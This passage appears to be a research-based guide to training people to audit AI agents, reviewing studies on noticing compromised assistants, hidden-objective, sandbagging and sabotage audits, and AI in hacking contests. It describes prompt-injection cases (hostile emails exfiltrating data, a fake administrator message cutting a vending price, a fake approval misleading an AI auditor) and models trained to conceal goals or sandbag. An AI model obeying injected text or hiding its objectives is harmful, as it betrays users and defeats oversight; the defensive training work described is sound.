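Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice an agent working against them when nobody has asked them to look. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab with nine scenarios and secretly compromised the agent in each. The 303 participants, recruited online, each did three scenarios in about 40 minutes. In one scenario, a hostile email made an email assistant collect personal information, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. In another, a poisoned document led a coding agent to recommend a malicious software package. Li and colleagues then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual and, if so, what.

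In the group that saw only a single warning at the start, Li and colleagues report that 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked about anything unusual, and 2.7% also described the attack correctly. They call these shares of participants, but the figures exactly fit shares of tasks. They equal 47 and 15 out of 549, which is three tasks for each of the 183 people their results table puts in this group. Elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances.

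Stronger warnings helped. People noticed something 20% of the time with a reminder beside every response and 25% of the time with an alert that interrupted their work. The alert helped much more when the output was easy to check, raising the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

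Technical experts did no better than other participants, and in some scenarios they did worse. With the single warning, they noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. None of them noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work without questioning how the agent produced it. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. The 8.1% probably represents three people out of 37, and a gap as large as the one between 6.8% and 9.6% would arise about a quarter of the time if expertise made no difference. It is safer to conclude that expertise didn't protect people than that it harmed them.

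Because every scenario contained an attack, someone who answered "yes" each time would have scored perfectly. The alerts may therefore have made people better at recognising attacks or simply more suspicious. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the share who described the attack correctly also rose, from 2.7% to 17.2%.

Li and colleagues recommend HAT-Lab as training because over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack in the two groups with stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. Nobody tested whether these people detected more attacks afterwards. People who missed the attacks often came away trusting agents more.

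### Teams that audited models with planted flaws

HAT-Lab participants were users with other work to do, but researchers have also run exercises for people whose only job is to find out what is wrong with a model. In the best known, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, such as a preference for answers that ended with a film recommendation, and to conceal that it was doing so. They report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

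This is good evidence that people can find a flaw that a model conceals. But all four teams examined the same flawed model, so their success doesn't show how often they would have reported a flaw in a sound one. The exercise also works only once for each person, because it depends on not knowing the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model with its training data, which a firm could use with trainees who haven't read about it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer more variety in *AuditBench*, which has 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, but they tested AI investigators on them, not people.

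*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models. Three were sound, and two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. Three or four auditors then had to identify the two sandbaggers. In a trial with simple models, they caught one of the two and raised no false alarms. For the final round, the first team gave two of the sound models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

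After 160 person-hours, the auditors were right about one model out of five. They gave each of the three sound models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and cleared one of the flawed ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they were right about two. One sound model was a padded copy, made to look larger, of the small model they used as a trusted comparison. They expected a larger model to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

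The rules probably made this worse. To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any sound model, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their confidence to meet the threshold. One team and ten models are too few to establish a typical false-alarm rate, but the exercise shows how easily people who expect to find a bad system can suspect a sound one.

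Open misbehaviour is much easier to find. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two normal ones. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does such audits at the company had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary had identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the few incriminating ones. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A trainee who reads only the summary of a test run could miss saboteurs in the same way.

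*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with human auditors. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then made 12 sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, trying in each to tell whether a project was honest. They had the code, the logs and AI tools, and they could rerun experiments. Each audit lasted 90 minutes, and every 30 minutes the auditor wrote down a probability of sabotage and up to five guesses about how the researcher might have done it.

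The auditors did little better than chance. Given one sabotaged and one honest audit picked at random, they assigned the sabotaged one a higher probability of sabotage about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a probability of at least 50% counts as a flag, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 honest ones. They fully identified only 17% of the planted problems. In one project with three major problems, four of five auditors correctly explained the same one, and none found the other two.

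After each audit, auditors received a description of the result and the sabotage, but their later audits were no more accurate than their first. This is weak evidence against practice, because most people did only a few audits, the projects varied in difficulty, and the feedback was brief.

An email assistant should be easier to audit than these research projects, whose auditors had to tell deliberate sabotage from honest mistakes, often with no decisive test. An auditor who suspects that Dana's assistant will leak the salary list can test the suspicion by trying to make it do so.

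### What a flag is worth when flaws are rare

Suppose a trainee audits 20 versions of the assistant, of which 8 are flawed. The trainee flags 6 of the flawed versions and 3 of the 12 sound ones. The hit rate is 6/8, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 3/12, or 25%. Six of the nine flags are correct, or 67%.

Now suppose the same person audits 1,000 live systems, of which 2% are flawed, with the same two rates:

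| | 20 practice systems, 8 flawed | 1,000 live systems, 20 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 6 | 15 |
| Flawed and missed | 2 | 5 |
| Sound but flagged | 3 | 245 |
| Sound and cleared | 9 | 735 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 6% |
| Share of cleared systems that are flawed | 18% | 0.7% |

The auditor is no worse than before, but there are far more sound systems to flag by mistake. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of systems that are flawed, the share of flags that are right is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For half of the flags to be right when 2% of systems are flawed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to about 1.5%. Shenoy and colleagues did the same calculation for their auditors and found that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flags would be correct.

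Whether 6% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a colleague can check each flag in an hour, the firm spends 260 hours to find 15 flaws, or about 17 hours per flaw. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a leaked salary list. If each flag stops a release for a week, the same auditor will do more harm than good. The best way to reduce false alarms is to demonstrate the harm before reporting it, which is often possible with an email assistant.

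A trainee's hit and false-alarm rates on a set of 20 are rough estimates. Six hits out of eight is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%, and three false alarms out of 12 with a true false-alarm rate from about 5% to 57%.

### An audit exercise on the email assistant

Dana's firm can begin by testing whether trainees notice a compromised assistant. Trainees use the practice assistant for ordinary office work, and the organisers compromise it for a random half of them. Afterwards everyone answers HAT-Lab's neutral question about anything unusual. The answers from trainees whose assistant was sound give a false-alarm rate, which HAT-Lab couldn't provide. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a useful next step. In its code review experiment, the researchers told people who had missed a flaw that one existed and had them look again.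 A trainee who then finds the problem has the knowledge but didn't think to use it. Since the test involves deception, the firm should get consent to simulated attacks beforehand and explain everything afterwards, as Li and colleagues did.

For the audits themselves, the organisers need many versions of the assistant. They can build most of them by changing a few settings, and pair each flaw with a sound arrangement that looks much the same:

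| Flaw | Sound arrangement that looks similar |
|---|---|
| The search tool can open every file that Dana can open | The tool's settings list every folder, but the file server allows only the current project |
| Text in a calendar invitation can trigger an outside email without approval | Invitations reach the model, but Dana must approve every outside email |
| The approval box shows only the model's description of a message | The box shows the description, the real address and the attachment |
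| The summary window loads images from any web address | The window loads only images stored inside the program |

Trainees can't tell these versions apart by reading the settings, so they have to test what the assistant does. Some sound versions should also have harmless quirks, such as an occasional sentence in French, so that odd behavior alone doesn't indicate a flaw. Each trainee needs a written statement of what the assistant may do in order to judge whether it is flawed. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors a list of things that didn't count as flaws, including messy code and errors that left the main result unchanged.

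Irrelevant details can give the answer away. If the organisers edited only the flawed versions last week, trainees can identify them from the file dates. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested an AI auditor on planted flaws. The researchers first checked that every flawed model answered queries in the same form as its sound counterpart, a precaution worth copying. Trainees should also submit each audit before they receive the next version, so that they can't find the flaw by comparing settings.

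Beginners, though, can learn a lot from comparison. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a game in which auditors receive two models, one harmful and one safe, and get hints as they work. The first exercise can similarly pair a flawed assistant with a sound one. After that, trainees get single versions, each with a 40% chance of a flaw. The organisers should randomly decide whether each version is flawed, independently of the others, rather than fix the total at 8 flawed versions in 20, because a trainee who knows the total can deduce the last few answers by counting.

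In the final batch, each version has a 5% chance of a flaw, and trainees get half an hour for each of 20 versions. About 36% of such batches contain no flaw. On average, a trainee with the rates in the worked example would raise about five false alarms per batch and find less than one real flaw. Most practice should still use the 40% mix, since trainees who rarely see a flaw get little practice in recognising one.

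### Deciding when to stop

Because the system may be sound, trainees need a rule for when to stop searching, which they can base on the map they drew in the attack lab. Suppose outsiders can reach the model by email, calendar invitation or shared document, and data can leave through the sending tool, the summary window or a saved file. These three entry points and three exits make nine paths. If the auditor runs 60 varied attacks on each path, the 540 runs take about three hours at 20 seconds each. If none succeeds, the auditor can stop and report that attacks like those tried probably succeed less than 5% of the time on any given path. Testing the permissions directly can rule out some paths with far fewer runs.

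The auditor should also list the paths that nobody tested, so that readers can decide whether to pay for more testing. Taylor and colleagues' auditors ran out of time before applying their best method to every model, and later analysis suggested that doing so would have corrected two of their mistakes.

Paying one person to audit for longer may not be the best use of money. In Shenoy and colleagues' data, two separate 30-minute audits together scored 31.6% on identifying major problems, compared with 18.4% for a single 60-minute audit. The combined score assumes that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from both reports, but the result is still a good reason to have two trainees audit each version separately before they discuss it.

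### The report and its score

Each trainee's report should contain:

- the probability that this version is flawed
- for each suspected flaw, the steps that reproduce it, the harm that follows and a repair
- the paths tested, with the number of attempts on each
- the paths not tested.

A probability is more useful than a yes or no because the owner can weigh it against the downsides of a delay. Shenoy and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where 1 means flawed and 0 means sound. Lower is better, and trainees get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, if a trainee believes there is a 60% chance of a flaw, writing 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while writing 90% to look decisive gives 0.33. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors averaged 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 they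 would have scored by always writing 50%.

The organisers should score the diagnosis separately from the level of suspicion, since a trainee can be suspicious of a flawed assistant for the wrong reason. Conversely, one of Shenoy and colleagues' auditors worked out exactly what was wrong with a project but put the chance of sabotage below 50%.

Trainees will sometimes find a real flaw that nobody planted. If a trainee reproduces a leak in a version the organisers thought was sound, the report is correct, and the organisers should correct the answer key and rescore everyone.

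### The debrief

The debrief should go back through the trainee's own log rather than give only a short note such as "flawed, calendar route", which is about as much feedback as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors received. If the trainee missed a flaw, the organiser finds when the evidence was on the screen or establishes that it never appeared. *AuditBench* lists three ways its AI investigators failed even when they had tools that could expose the hidden behaviour: they used the tool too little, couldn't separate the important output from the noise, or saw the evidence but didn't form the right explanation. Human auditors could plausibly fail in the same ways. A trainee who never tested calendar invitations needs to get better at mapping attack routes, while one who watched the assistant open the salary list and moved on needs practice in reading logs.

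Trainees should also review the findings they dropped. Of the 22 problems that Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had fully identified after 30 minutes, only 13 still earned full credit at 90 minutes. Inconsistent grading may account for some of the change, but a trainee who deleted a correct finding can usually explain why.

When a trainee raises a false alarm, the organiser asks which test would have given a different result on a flawed version, and the trainee runs it. For example, a trainee who flagged the broad folder settings can ask the search tool for the salary list and see the file server deny the request. The trainee then puts their hit rate and false-alarm rate into the 2% column of the table. A trainee whose flags were right two-thirds of the time in practice may find that more than nine in ten would be wrong at work, which should show them why a reproduced leak belongs in the report.

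## Deciding when trainees may use AI

A trainee who gets stuck on any of these exercises can now give the settings and logs to an AI agent and submit whatever it returns. Trainees will probably use such agents every day at work, so a complete ban would make the practice less realistic. But a trainee who lets the agent do the exercise may learn very little. The right rule depends on what AI can do in these exercises and on what people learn when it helps them.

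### What AI can do in contests and ranges

AI agents now beat most human teams at puzzle contests. Tang, Janis and colleagues hosted a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and ran several agents on the same set (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It took about four hours of running time and cost about $95. Its model dates from 2025, and newer models are much stronger.

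Agents have also improved quickly on cyber ranges. In spring 2026, no model had solved a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

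In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams with and without AI. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, though the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster, but a human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32. The human team's lead is a year old and may not have lasted.

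In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company doesn't claim that the agents caused the good results, and strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

Agents do less well on real systems. Irregular, a company that evaluates models, built a test from such systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 (15%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era*, written after a 2026 contest, argues that AI's success there carries over less well to professional assessments. Include Security sells such assessments, so it has an interest in this claim, but Irregular's figures fit it. They also suggest that the gap is closing fast.

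AI can also attack AI agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. The model was rewarded for successful attacks on a group of other models, which were being trained to resist it at the same time. GPT-Red can try an attack on its target, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, had to write an attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human attackers on average. It did much better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still.

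They add in a footnote that this doesn't make GPT-Red generally better than people, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. This limit matters for training because, in the arena scenarios, GPT-Red and the human players only had to find the wording. The comparison also uses averages, so it doesn't show how GPT-Red compares with the best human attackers.

A test outside the arena was closer to a real attack. GPT-Red received three goals, a simulation to practise on and a description of its target, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. People picked the target and the goals, and GPT-Red found the weakness.

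OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the arena on that model, every one failed. Weeks spent perfecting the wording of such attacks would have been of little use against GPT-5.6, which is another reason for trainees to spend that time mapping an agent's inputs and exits.

### Doing better with AI and learning from it

Contest scores rose sharply once capable agents were available. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF contest. In 2026 the top 50 teams solved every challenge and tied. In each of the previous five years, the teams ranked 6 to 50 solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

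Kearns and colleagues couldn't see who used AI. But teams solved new challenges within minutes of the opening, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

They also suggest that AI may be holding back returning players. Among players whose second contest came before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because a player can improve and still fall in rank if everyone else improves more. The earlier group also comes from only 2021 and 2022, and the organisers expanded the beginner track in 2022. If that attracted more beginners, returning players would have moved up the rankings without getting better.

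Tang and colleagues gave 41 of the 95 people in their contest an AI assistant and recorded the conversations. Beforehand, 80% of the 41 expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players typically sent back the result within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion after reviewing it. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the logs and thought players were just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

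Experience with AI seems to have made up for some missing security knowledge. Among players who knew little about security but had often used AI for it, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Only 22 players had little security knowledge, so each percentage describes about a dozen people. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether any of them could later solve a similar challenge alone.

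One player with no security experience asked the AI assistant for explanations and used them to decide what to try next. This player solved several challenges and came second among players with no experience. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts in general, though the gap may be partly because people do this more on challenges that are too hard for them.

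*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a 2025 contest that required players to use AI. A language model classified 48 conversations, and two people who checked 15 of its labels agreed with 12. In 29 conversations, the AI led the work and the player mainly asked for answers; these averaged fewer than two rounds. In seven, the player and AI worked through the problem together, over about ten rounds.

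The 17 teams that steered the AI by hand solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. The two teams with fully autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy caused the higher scores, because experienced teams were probably more likely to build agents. The averages also exclude the 16 of 38 teams that never submitted a valid solution. Xi and colleagues haven't measured learning yet, but they plan to add tests before and after future contests.

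The most hopeful account of a beginner is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), which followed one of its two authors for almost a year. She had about six years of experience in IT but none in hacking. With an AI agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national contest and failed the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours. One challenge took her seven hours, though surveyed players averaged less than two, and another took her four hours, though they averaged nearly eight.

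The survey covered 29 players, most of whom also used AI in some way, and some challenges received as few as four answers. It therefore can't show what the novice gained from AI. She reported that the agent gave her an overview of where to start, the point at which many beginners in Mattei and colleagues' study got stuck. She also felt able to solve beginners' challenges alone afterwards, but nobody tested this.

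Research on programming gives a clearer answer because it measures the skill people keep as well as their results with AI. Schachner and Wachter cite Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which people did programming tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI learned less and did not finish significantly faster. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which AI hints helped beginners fix errors in their programs, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the hints.

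Neither study was about security, and people might have learned more by using AI differently. But both give good reason to doubt that a trainee who scores high with AI has learned the skill. The earlier evidence for CTFs doesn't answer that question, because Cole's classroom comparison and the Dropbox pilot both predate these agents, so players had to work out the solutions themselves.

### The rules organisers have tried

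*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who has won Australia's largest contest several times, argues that open CTF contests no longer cleanly measure human skill and won't recover. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), the security company OtterSec calls the contests "pay-to-win" because a model released the day before can immediately solve a challenge that took months to write. OtterSec hopes better formats can fix this. It has committed $100,000 to the effort and become more selective about sponsoring jeopardy contests.

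The tie at picoCTF supports the critics on rankings. An employer can no longer assume that a high place in an open online contest reflects the player's own skill. But people also use these challenges for practice, and a challenge that an AI can solve in five minutes can still teach a person who works through it. The 2019 picoCTF drew 39,349 participants while it was running. The organisers then kept the challenges available, and by late 2020 the platform had 115,879 registered users.

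Organisers who want to save the rankings have tried three approaches.

**Bans.** EPFL, a Swiss university, banned AI at the on-site final of its LakeCTF, where teams had eight hours to solve about 20 challenges. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of the founders, said players reacted very positively and enjoyed going back to basics. The organisers of RITSEC 2026 also banned the use of language models to solve challenges and enforced it strictly, according to *ritsec 2026*. When a ban is effective, scores reflect what people can do themselves, and nobody can buy an advantage with a better model.

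Bans on AI are harder to enforce at larger events. Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* advertises a 24-hour contest with more than 60 teams of six, so enforcing a ban there would mean monitoring more than 360 people overnight. For online contests, Kearns and colleagues doubt that organisers can keep detecting AI use at scale. A firm with ten trainees in one room can enforce a ban much more easily.

At KalmarCTF, teams could declare that they used little AI and appear on a separate scoreboard. This scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. *CTFs and AI*, a comparison of organisers' options, points out that teams can still cheat. It also describes how NorthSec 2026 asked players to report AI use with each flag, which leaves the problem of how to classify challenges where AI "helped a bit".

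Separate scoreboards let people who use AI and people who don't both take part. They work better in training than in prize contests, because trainees who know that their practice scores won't affect their pay have little reason to hide that they used AI. The organiser can then use their reports to see which exercises people can't yet do alone.

**Exercises designed for AI.** Some organisers expect players to use AI, so they change the task or the scoring. Tang and colleagues suggest challenges that require long interaction with a changing system, because agents often failed at those. This may work for one contest, but newer models have since beaten the institute's hardest range. Organisers who rely on AI's weaknesses will therefore have to keep replacing their challenges.

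Xi and colleagues instead scored how players used AI. In 2025, creativity counted for half the marks, solved challenges for 30% and the presentation for 20%. Teams had to submit their conversations or their agents' logs, and they got no marks for a flag if the log didn't show where it came from. One team's script went through several plausible steps and then printed a flag that someone had typed into it, so the organisers rejected the solution. Logs help catch this kind of cheating, but Xi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete log doesn't prove that anyone learned anything.

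One of their tracks is especially relevant to people who will secure agents. Eighteen teams of beginners had five weeks to build their own agents and use them on five challenges. Fourteen teams added safeguards, such as blocking the agent from reading the flag directly. Building agents takes a lot of time, but trainees see for themselves how an agent chooses its next action and what can divert it.

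### Matching the rule to the purpose

Each of these rules suits a different purpose, so a programme can use all three. For Dana's firm, that could mean the following:

| Purpose | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | No AI for finding the flaw or the attack, but AI may help with running the practice system | The guided puzzle and the short search |
| Measuring a person's own skill | No AI | A new version of an exercise the trainee has already done |
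| Practising the job | The AI tools that the firm's engineers use, with logs | The full copy of the assistant |
| Learning to supervise AI | The organisers supply the AI's findings | A report with errors in it |

Beginners should work out the central idea themselves, because that is what the exercise is meant to teach. Mattei and colleagues saw beginners lose a lot of time to technical details, and an AI that explains error messages can save them some of it. Tang and colleagues also propose an assistant that asks for the learner's hypothesis before giving a hint, begins with concepts rather than commands, and gives less detail as the learner improves. The firm could build this into the hints for the early stages, but it should first check that trainees can't talk the assistant into revealing the answer.

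The strongest argument against any unaided practice is that nobody will work without AI on the job. If an engineer with an agent finds more flaws than one without, trainees may be wasting the hours they spend reading logs by hand. Tang and colleagues found that players who knew AI better than security did respectable work, which supports this view.

But the best results in their contest came from people who knew both. The developers of the top agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by occasionally helping it, which raised its score to 5,700 points and put it first. In one case, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. Someone experienced in reverse engineering told it to read the code instead.

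These developers knew which challenges had failed and had extra time, so first place overstates what a team could do live. Better agents will also get stuck less often. How much a person must be able to do alone to supervise an agent is an open question, and none of these studies measured it. Until someone does, it seems prudent to have every trainee trace at least one leak from the first email to the outgoing message without help.

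After that, the firm can allow AI wherever its engineers use it. To check whether a trainee learned anything from an exercise done with AI, an organiser can give them a similar one the next day without it. For example, the first exercise might put hostile text in an email and the second might put it in a calendar invitation. If the trainee has no idea where to start on the second, the agent probably solved most of the first.

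### Practice in checking AI findings

People who use AI in security work have to decide which of its findings to believe, and some already struggle with this. In the 2026 picoCTF, some players' agents found fake flags on websites that claimed to have the answers and submitted them unchecked. Some of these players contacted the organisers to contest their disqualification or ask for the websites to be taken down. Kearns and colleagues call this preliminary evidence from a small share of players.

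Dana's firm can train for this with a report about one version of the email assistant. The organisers run an AI agent on a version with known flaws and keep its report, because real mistakes are more instructive than invented ones. If the agent makes too few mistakes, they add some. Suppose the final report lists 12 findings:

- five real leaks
- four false claims, including one that quotes a secret string from an earlier run
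- three correct observations that do no harm, such as a broad folder setting that the file server overrides.

The report also leaves out two real flaws. Trainees must reproduce each reported leak or describe the test that ruled it out, then list the paths the agent never tried.

A single score would reward the wrong habits, because a trainee could get five of the 12 findings right by accepting them all, or seven by rejecting them all. The organisers should report separately how many real leaks the trainee confirmed and how many of the other findings the trainee wrongly accepted.

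Trainees should also write down what they expect before running any command the AI suggests. This takes longer than the 23 seconds typical in Tang and colleagues' contest, but it gives them something to compare with the result. If the AI predicts that the search tool will return the salary list and the tool denies the request, the trainee should find out why before trying the next suggestion.

An AI agent that inspects the assistant can also be attacked, because it reads the same hostile emails. In a later version of the exercise, one message can claim that the security team has already approved the search tool. If the agent believes this, it may skip that tool and report that everything is fine. A trainee who compares the report with their own map can notice that the tool is missing. The agent should run inside the isolated lab, like the assistant it inspects.

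## Assessing what a trainee can do

After these exercises, Dana's firm has scores for each trainee and must decide who may audit a new assistant alone. The scores help only if they are both reliable and valid. A score is reliable if it would stay about the same on another day, with different tasks of the same kind, or with a different marker. It is valid for the firm's purpose if people with higher scores find more flaws in the firm's own systems. A typing test would be very reliable but not valid here, because typing skill has almost nothing to do with finding leaks.

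### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a test has three tasks and a trainee must solve two to pass. A trainee who can solve only one gets another right by luck, which raises the score from 33% to 67%, a pass. On a twelve-task test with a pass mark of eight, the same trainee would solve four, and one lucky answer would raise the score from 33% to only 42%.

A weak trainee is less likely to pass a longer test by luck. Someone with a 40% chance of solving any given task passes the three-task test 35% of the time and the twelve-task test only 6% of the time. Someone with an 80% chance fails the short test 10% of the time and the long one 7% of the time. The extra tasks therefore mainly reduce the firm's risk of approving people who aren't ready.

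Hands-on tests need many tasks because a single task is often a poor measure of skill. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991) describes US Marine riflemen who performed 15 practical tasks twice. The correlation between the two attempts (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) ranged from 0.17 to 0.73 across tasks, with a median of 0.39.

If every pair of tasks correlates at *r*, the reliability of a test of *k* tasks is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.25, three tasks give a reliability of 0.50 and twelve give 0.80. The tasks have to be separate, though. If four of the twelve start with the same login problem, a trainee who can't solve it fails all four for lack of one skill.

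### What predicts success on a cyber range

The most relevant study of validity comes from GAMBiT, a US research project on how attackers' mental biases affect their decisions. The project needed skilled attackers, and *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes how it narrowed 269 candidates to 61. The researchers then compared how well a CTF they had written and the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a hands-on certificate in penetration testing, predicted success on the project's cyber range.

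*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a company network with about 40 simulated machines. Participants had to extend their access, identify valuable systems and steal sensitive files. The designers measured progress along the most efficient route they had planned, so someone who found a different route may have received too little credit. They also planted decoys, such as accounts whose names wrongly suggested administrator rights.

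OSCP holders scored higher on the CTF than other participants (*p* < 0.001) and got further on the range (*p* = 0.002). CTF scores and progress on the range had a rank correlation of 0.344, so the two rankings shared about 12% of their variance. Of two participants picked at random, the one with the higher CTF score would get further on the range about 62% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. With 61 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55.

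After the researchers accounted for who held the certificate, CTF scores explained another 5.2% of the variance in progress. This is close to the smallest addition that a study of this size can distinguish from chance. The certificate evidently already reflected much of what the CTF measured.

A test that correlates only weakly with job performance can still be useful for screening. The National Research Council gives an invented example of 400 people whose test scores and job performance correlate at 0.40. Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. But only 45 of the high scorers perform above average. An employer could use such a test to avoid many bad hires but not to pick out the best candidate.

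The GAMBiT correlation may also be too low, because the researchers had already screened out weak candidates. Test scores predict less when everyone in a group is fairly good, an effect called range restriction.

A more serious limitation is that participants attacked an invented company in a simulation, and the researchers didn't measure whether they found flaws in real systems. The OSCP exam is quite similar to the range. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) describes it as an attack on six machines in just under 24 hours, followed by about a day to write a report. The certificate therefore predicted performance on a similar task, and neither task involved AI agents.

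The GAMBiT researchers propose accepting the OSCP certificate as evidence of skill and testing people who don't have it. This is sensible because preparing for the OSCP can cost thousands of dollars, and a firm that required the certificate would turn away capable people who can't pay.

### What a course score leaves out

The Swedish armed forces use a paper test to help choose conscripts for cyber defence. The three-hour test has 36 questions on computing and 38 on reasoning, mathematics and similar abilities. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) reports that 62 candidates took it, and 27 of them later completed the training.

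Sweden's general ability test for conscripts explained an estimated 20% of the variance in course scores, and adding the cyber test raised this to 34%. These estimates are corrected for range restriction. The uncorrected shares among the 27 people were 5% and 27%.

The correction estimates the correlation for everyone as *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²), where *r* is the correlation among the people selected and *u* is the standard deviation of test scores among everyone divided by the standard deviation among those selected. For the general test, *r* was 0.22 and *u* was 2.25, which gives 0.45, and squaring that gives 20%. If, for illustration, the standard deviation of CTF scores among all 269 candidates had been 1.5 times that among the 61, the same formula would raise GAMBiT's 0.344 to about 0.48.

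The Swedish paper test seems to predict better than GAMBiT's hands-on one, but it had an easier outcome to predict. That outcome was marks in academic courses, some of them from group work. A test of reasoning should predict results in exams that also depend on reasoning, and the ability questions correlated with course scores at 0.61, compared with only 0.12 for the computing questions. The researchers suggest that computing knowledge might matter more for supervisors' ratings or cyber exercises, but they had no data on either.

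A course score also leaves out much of an auditor's job, such as deciding where to look in an unfamiliar system, persisting when nothing turns up and convincing the owner that a flaw matters. The Swedish paper cites a 2019 study by Dreibelbis that came closer to measuring job performance. Among 139 people in cyber security jobs, supervisors' ratings correlated with conscientiousness at 0.30 and with problem-solving ability at 0.29, but were not significantly related to technical knowledge. Like a course score, though, a supervisor's rating doesn't count the flaws a person finds, and knowledge may have shown no relationship because people who already have these jobs all know enough to do them.

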